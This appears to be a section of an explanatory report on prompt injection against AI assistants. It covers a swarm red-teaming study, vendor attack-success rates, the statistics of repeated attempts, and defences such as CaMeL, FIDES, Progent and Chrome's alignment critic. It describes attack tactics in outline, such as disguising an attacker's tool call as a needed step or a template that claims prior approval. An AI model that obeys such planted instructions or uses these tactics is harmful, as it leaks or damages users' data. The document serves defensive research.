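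The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. The agents saw the best attempts so far and posted notes on shared whiteboards. Each team started with a strategy from a library that the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. The agents could not see the target's reasoning, and Google turned off the filters and other protections that normally surround Gemini.

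The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
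| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust model tested, but the strongest swarm still broke it in about a third of scenarios. Because the test used only 100 scenarios, the model's true resistance rate at the full budget could be roughly 56% to 75%.

The same model was also the best attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that its agents agreed on promising ideas sooner and were better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required. As attackers, the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. A robustness score therefore depends on the attackers available at the time of the test, and a model may become easier to break as attackers improve. Defenders improve too, and resistance to the same swarm with the same budget rose from 1% for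 Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, so it cannot show which company's assistant is safest. Google's researchers also designed the scenarios, built the attacker and tested their own company's models. The open models' low scores are striking, but comparing Google's models with other commercial models would need outside testers.

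### Whether obeying a harmless instruction matters

Recording a false heart rate is much less serious than sending a stranger the user's files. A model might follow an odd but innocent instruction and still refuse a dangerous one. If so, the swarm's success rate would overstate the danger to users.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for their attacks because they wanted to measure whether a model respects the source of an instruction. If every attack in a test asks for something obviously malicious, a model can pass by recognising the malice, even if it would follow instructions from anyone. They also argue that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they make a ransomware attack.

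Both arguments have merit, though the study tested only single tool calls and did not show that its attackers could carry out such a sequence. Recognising malice also fails as a defence when the harm depends on facts the model doesn't have. In the Arena's scenario, the seemingly harmless act of marking an email as read made the user miss a contract deadline.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used AgentDojo's harmful goals and left Google's outer protections on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the swarm's method broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts, while an existing public attack program broke 2. These rates are far lower than in the main test, but the attacker was weaker and the budget much smaller, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the harmful goals. The main test is good evidence that models do not reliably rank instructions by their source,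 but much weaker evidence about how often an attacker could cause serious harm.

### Rates in recent system cards

Vendors publish their own rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, in a passage that Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces, compares several vendors' models on one benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

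| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are much lower than the 20.0%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded, as did an average of 3.77% of attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests. OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. These results are consistent with the 20.0% because they come from different attacks and count success in different ways.

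To interpret a rate, one needs to know who attacked, how often they could try, and which protections were on:

| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Protections outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | Off | 3.70% of attempts succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | On | 0% of attempts succeeded |
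| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | GPT-Red | GPT-Red could revise its drafts | Off | 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| Gemini 4 Argon, unrelated tool calls | Swarm of Gemini 4 Argon agents | 320 per scenario | Off | 34% of scenarios broken |

The Gemini result comes from the autumn 2026 swarm study, not from a system card. The Claude and GPT rates date from the summer, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the table does not rank the newest models.

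Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 also confirms the 31.5% figure that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards. Anthropic kept all 129 web environments in this test out of training.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

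If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 0.05%, the success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, that chance is about 5% over 100 attempts and 39% over 1,000.

Published results can be used to check the assumption that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, and the browser tests of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 show in how many of the 129 scenarios an attack succeeded within 10 attempts. The rates in the table are for models without added safeguards, except that The Decoder describes its attacks as breaking through Opus 4.5's safeguards.

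| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a random scenario still has only a 1% chance of succeeding, because every attempt on the same scenario has the same result.

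The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever the rate varies between scenarios. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p rises, so further attempts add little in scenarios that are already easy to attack. Its average over many scenarios is therefore lower than its value at their average rate. A vendor with a low average rate per attempt may still have a few scenarios where attacks succeed almost every time.

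Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the success rate rises as the attack goes on. The swarm study measured a version of this, in which the swarm used what it learned in earlier scenarios to break later ones. When the swarm attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a frozen library of strategies, the model resisted 34% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the library started empty but the swarm could add each successful attack to it, resistance fell to 5%. A formula based on the initial success rate could predict too few successes for an attacker like this.

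Attempts on different people are not independent. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 assistants that run the same model, and the average success rate is 0.05%, the average number of victims is five, just as it would be if the attempts were independent. But most emails might fail everywhere while a rare one works on thousands of assistants, and a vendor that planned for about five victims each time would be unprepared for the rare one.

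### What a rate of zero can show

No prompt injection attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser with Anthropic's safeguards on, which led The Decoder to title its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but a test can produce zero successes even if the true attack success rate is above zero.

The 3/n bound applies when n independent attempts all fail. For the browser test's 1,290 attempts, it gives an upper limit of about 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But the measured rates show that the ten attempts on each scenario were related, so it is safer to count scenarios. With 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breached within ten attempts.

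Even this limit applies only to attacks like those tested, regardless of the number of trials. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked it. Testing more scenarios would have made that perfect score look more certain, but it would not have shown what a stronger attacker could do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about its alignment tests, a different kind of safety test, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

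### Whether a low rate is enough

Willison, who named prompt injection, has long argued that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. Most software can tolerate random errors in one case out of a hundred, but an attacker looks for that one case and repeats it once it is found. By this reasoning, cutting the attack success rate from 10% to 1% is welcome but doesn't make it safe to give an assistant access to something valuable.

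Vendors agree that a low attack success rate does not solve prompt injection, but they argue that lowering the rate still prevents harm. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports Anthropic's rate of about 1% in late 2025 as a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks much harder, more expensive and more complex.

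Lowering an attack's success rate can make it unprofitable. If each attempt costs the attacker k and succeeds with a constant probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and spends k/p. The attack loses money if k/p is more than a success is worth. Reducing p from 1% to 0.05% raises the average from 100 attempts to 2,000, which multiplies the cost by 20. But an email costs almost nothing to send, so k is large only if failed attempts have consequences, such as the vendor noticing them and closing the account. A low success rate therefore protects users much better when the vendor also watches for repeated failures.

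If an attacker sends an injection to a million assistants, it succeeds against an average of 10,000 at a 1% success rate and 500 at 0.05%. The vendor can fairly say that its work has spared 9,500 people, but Willison's objection still applies to the 500 who remain. A lower rate is a good reason to choose one model over another, since it reduces the total harm from attacks that reach many people.

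A low average attack success rate is a poor reason to trust an assistant with something its owner can't risk losing. If a targeted attacker has perfected an injection in private, the average across other people's attempts is little help in predicting whether that injection will work. Kurakin and colleagues advise developers to combine training with defences elsewhere in the system, rather than rely on training alone, because better models also make better attackers.

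## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Training and filters make an assistant less likely to obey an injection. System-level defences use ordinary software outside the model to restrict what the assistant can do when it obeys one anyway. OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer-support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits how much any customer can get back, which limits the loss even if nobody recognises the lie.

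An ordinary login doesn't provide this kind of limit. The assistant that hid the contract deadline had the user's permission to mark messages as read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised. Other software must decide whether each action is authorised, and it must work even when the model is wrong.

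### The Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" for agents: private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can leak a user's secrets, because an outsider can tell it what to take and where to send it. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in any session:

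- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Property C of Meta's rule is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta because it covers changes of state as well as external communication. The attack on the contract deadline changed the state of a message but sent nothing out of the mailbox, so a rule against external communication alone would not have stopped it.

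Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A developer can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each choice has a drawback. For example, a bot that reads only friends' mail can't summarise the rest of the inbox, and a friend may still forward a malicious message. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent should not run without supervision, such as human approval.

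An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. In one of Meta's examples, the agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate with the outside before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web may still be in the model's context, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

The rule is simple enough to apply on paper, but one untrusted sentence gives the entire session property A, even if that sentence has no influence on what the agent sends. A more precise defence has to track individual pieces of data.

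### CaMeL, from request to sent document

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The task needs all three of Meta's properties, because an outsider may have written part of the notes, the document is private, and the email leaves the system.

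CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with two language models. The privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and keeps track of the data:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
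2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. It passes the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The reply must have the form of an email address.
4. It stores the address in a variable. Because the address came from the notes, it inherits their tags.
5. It gets the document's name in the same way, then fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
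6. Before it sends the email, it runs a security policy. This is a Python function that receives the proposed tool call with the tags on its arguments, and allows or denies the call. In Willison's simplified version, the email goes out at once if the user's policies already trust the address. Otherwise CaMeL can ask the user.

If the notes contain an injection that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the 2023 design would send the document to the attacker even though the plan was right, because the address was wrong. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag that shows it came from the notes, so the policy can stop the email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection in the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, not add a step to the plan.

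But Bob's real address also comes from the notes. If he is a new contact, the user gets the same question whether or not the address is genuine, and has to know the right answer. An attacker could instead change the document's name. If the policy lets Bob read the substituted document, he will receive the wrong file without any warning.

CaMeL also makes the assistant somewhat less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results with OpenAI's o3 model, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The AutoDojo paper reports a much larger loss with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the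 privileged model has to write a working program without seeing the data.

### Why the guarantee covers unwritten attacks

A patch for the injection in Bob's notes would stop that one text, x₀, and perhaps others like it. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the text. Let F be the set of tool calls that the policy forbids, such as sending a private document to an unknown address, and let A again be the set of all texts an attacker could plant. The interpreter checks every call before it runs, so

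Pr[ a call in F runs | x ] = 0 for every x in A.

This holds even if an injection completely controls the quarantined model, because the check doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require anyone to find the worst x. The guarantee rules out a class of outcomes, even from attacks that nobody has written yet.

It depends, though, on correct tags, a policy that forbids everything the user would want forbidden, and an interpreter with no bugs that let a call bypass the check. An attack whose goal lies outside F is as likely to succeed as before.

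*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a more specific property, called noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted text cannot change any value marked as trusted. The paper applies the theorem to a CaMeL-style plan that takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email and sends that person a message. No injection in the email can change the message's subject or body. The address stays marked as untrusted, so a policy still has to decide whether to use it.

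Information can also leak without appearing in any message. If a later step runs only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees the step run learns that the file contains that word. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

### FIDES and Progent

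Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When data is combined, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

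The software then enforces two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Some tools must satisfy both rules and others only one.

FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner model can choose to read one. The planner's context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks later actions that require a trusted decision. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. This way, an attacker can influence only one bit of the information the planner receives, and a policy may allow that risk.

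On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a fixed attack succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with them on. AgentDojo's checker counted three successes with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and rejected all three. The 21 successes show that hiding text is not enough without policies. The results are weaker evidence about real deployments, because the researchers labelled every type of field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

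The policies reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete when there was no attack:

| AgentDojo setting | Done with no defence | Done with labels and policies only | Done with FIDES and policies | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

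The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where the agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES is designed to block the resulting payments. In travel, the policies interfered less, and GPT-4o's trouble with the hidden variables caused most of the losses. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel result from 41% to 68%.

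Progent checks each tool call against rules that allow or forbid certain tools and arguments, but it doesn't track where data came from. For example, a company might let its assistant email only company addresses. According to *Progent* (2025), a language model can set restrictions to suit the user's request and update them after a tool call. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require a rebuild. Narisetty and colleagues cite published results in which Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

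The updates are a weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the model may loosen the rules after reading an injection in a tool's output. Ordinary software still enforces the rules, but an attacker may have influenced what they allow.

### The adaptive evaluation of June 2026

Narisetty and colleagues call defences like these "out-of-band" because they work outside the channel that carries the attacker's text. Because developers had mostly tested such defences on static attack sets, the researchers propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence and its policy, and can:

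- optimise injections against the deployed system;
- forge the evidence that determines a text's label;
- deceive the user who approves an action;
- look for side channels.

The evaluators would measure how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much the defence costs to run. The protocol covers Progent, CaMeL and any similar defence with available code.

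The experiment they ran was much smaller. It tested only Progent, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the author of the rules. They used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and paired them with all the attacker's goals. Their tailored attack was a single handwritten template that presented the harmful action as a necessary step somebody had already approved. It was meant to persuade the model that updates Progent's rules. They ran everything three times, with these average results:

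| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks succeeding, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks succeeding, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks succeeding, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks done under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but the last column is weak evidence that it can withstand an adaptive attacker, because the test used only one attack template. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the template's gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why it was less effective on Slack than the standard attack. The office tasks can't show whether a defence helps, because no attack worked on them even without one.

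Some of the improvement may also come from the agent doing less. On Slack, the share of users' tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, and an agent that gets stuck on a user's task may never carry out the attacker's instructions either. The Banking results are better evidence that the defense works, because successful attacks fell sharply and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

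Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. AutoDojo offers somewhat stronger support, because its attacker did revise its injections and still gained nothing against Progent or CaMeL. Neither study tested an attacker with access to the model's weights or one that deliberately used only permitted actions.

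### What vendors have shipped

Products use looser versions of these ideas. OpenAI looks for a source (a way for an attacker to influence the assistant) combined with a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances). Its Safe Url system monitors one kind of sink. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. It also covers page visits in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Applications that ChatGPT creates or uses run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent.

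Fortune (2025) describes two further controls in Atlas. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's passwords, which limits Meta's property B. Watch mode limits property C by requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments and messages.

Google's design for agents in Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks every planned action against the user's goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't pass instructions to it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model has to try again, and after repeated failures the user can take over. Google Cloud describes the same check for Chrome's auto browse feature and says it vetoes a hijacked action instantly. But the critic is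 a language model and can make mistakes, particularly when the harmful action fits the user's task.

Chrome also limits which websites an agent can use. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data, but an agent that moves between sites can carry data across. Google's design gives each task one set of sites the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A separate component, which sees no untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant. Advertisements from unrelated sites never reach the model. Google's first release tracked only the second set.

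Ordinary software enforces some of Chrome's other limits. The agent can open an address it wrote itself only if that address is known and public, which makes it harder to hide private data in an address. It must also ask before it visits sites on a list that includes banks and medical services. Confirmation before a purchase or a message is less certain, because Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", and a hijacked model might not try.

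*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, shows why the boundary between websites matters. The researchers made Atlas, in agent mode, carry data from one site to another. They found that the conditions for the same theft also existed in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, if an injection succeeded. They informed the vendors, who may have changed their products since.

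A sandbox has to leave open the channels an assistant needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injection can still make the assistant send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Preventing this requires checking the data and the recipient, as CaMeL does, or having a person read the message before it is sent.

### Users who approve without reading

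Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but requests approval before using others. One careless approval can be enough for an injection to succeed, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve actions without considering them.

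Policies can reduce how often an agent asks for approval, because it has to ask only when an action fails a check. Kolluri and colleagues, at Microsoft, counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, gives the planning model the policies in advance so that it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that asked before every consequential action.

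Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten items for a to-do list, the user can declare the email trustworthy once and let the agent work through it. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user misses a malicious eleventh item, the agent will trust that too.

The experiment counted interruptions in tasks without attacks and assumed users would approve every legitimate request. It didn't test whether they would reject a malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval screens should show where the data came from, using labels the attacker can't alter, but leave the design of such screens to future work.

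### Harm within the rules

Policies are hard to write, even for experts. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He is nervous about any defence that requires ordinary users to think about policies. A strict policy blocks useful work, but any attacker who finds a gap in a loose one can exploit it.

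Some requirements also can't easily be enforced by checking one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose assistant must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL's policies run when the assistant calls a tool, so they have no natural way to require a later action. CaMeLoT maps every possible step of the plan and checks every path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

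None of these systems protects the content of an answer. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, an injection in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, even though the plan is intact and every tool call is legitimate. Such attacks are explicitly outside CaMeL's aims, but a false summary can still lead someone to pay the wrong invoice or miss a deadline.

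The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text has to determine what the assistant does. For example, a user may want it to add a meeting to the calendar whenever an email proposes one. FIDES can limit the email's influence on the plan to a yes or no, but the date and guest list still come from the sender. Software can restrict the damage further, for instance by allowing new events while blocking invitations to strangers, but it can't determine whether the meeting is genuine. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such defences, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.
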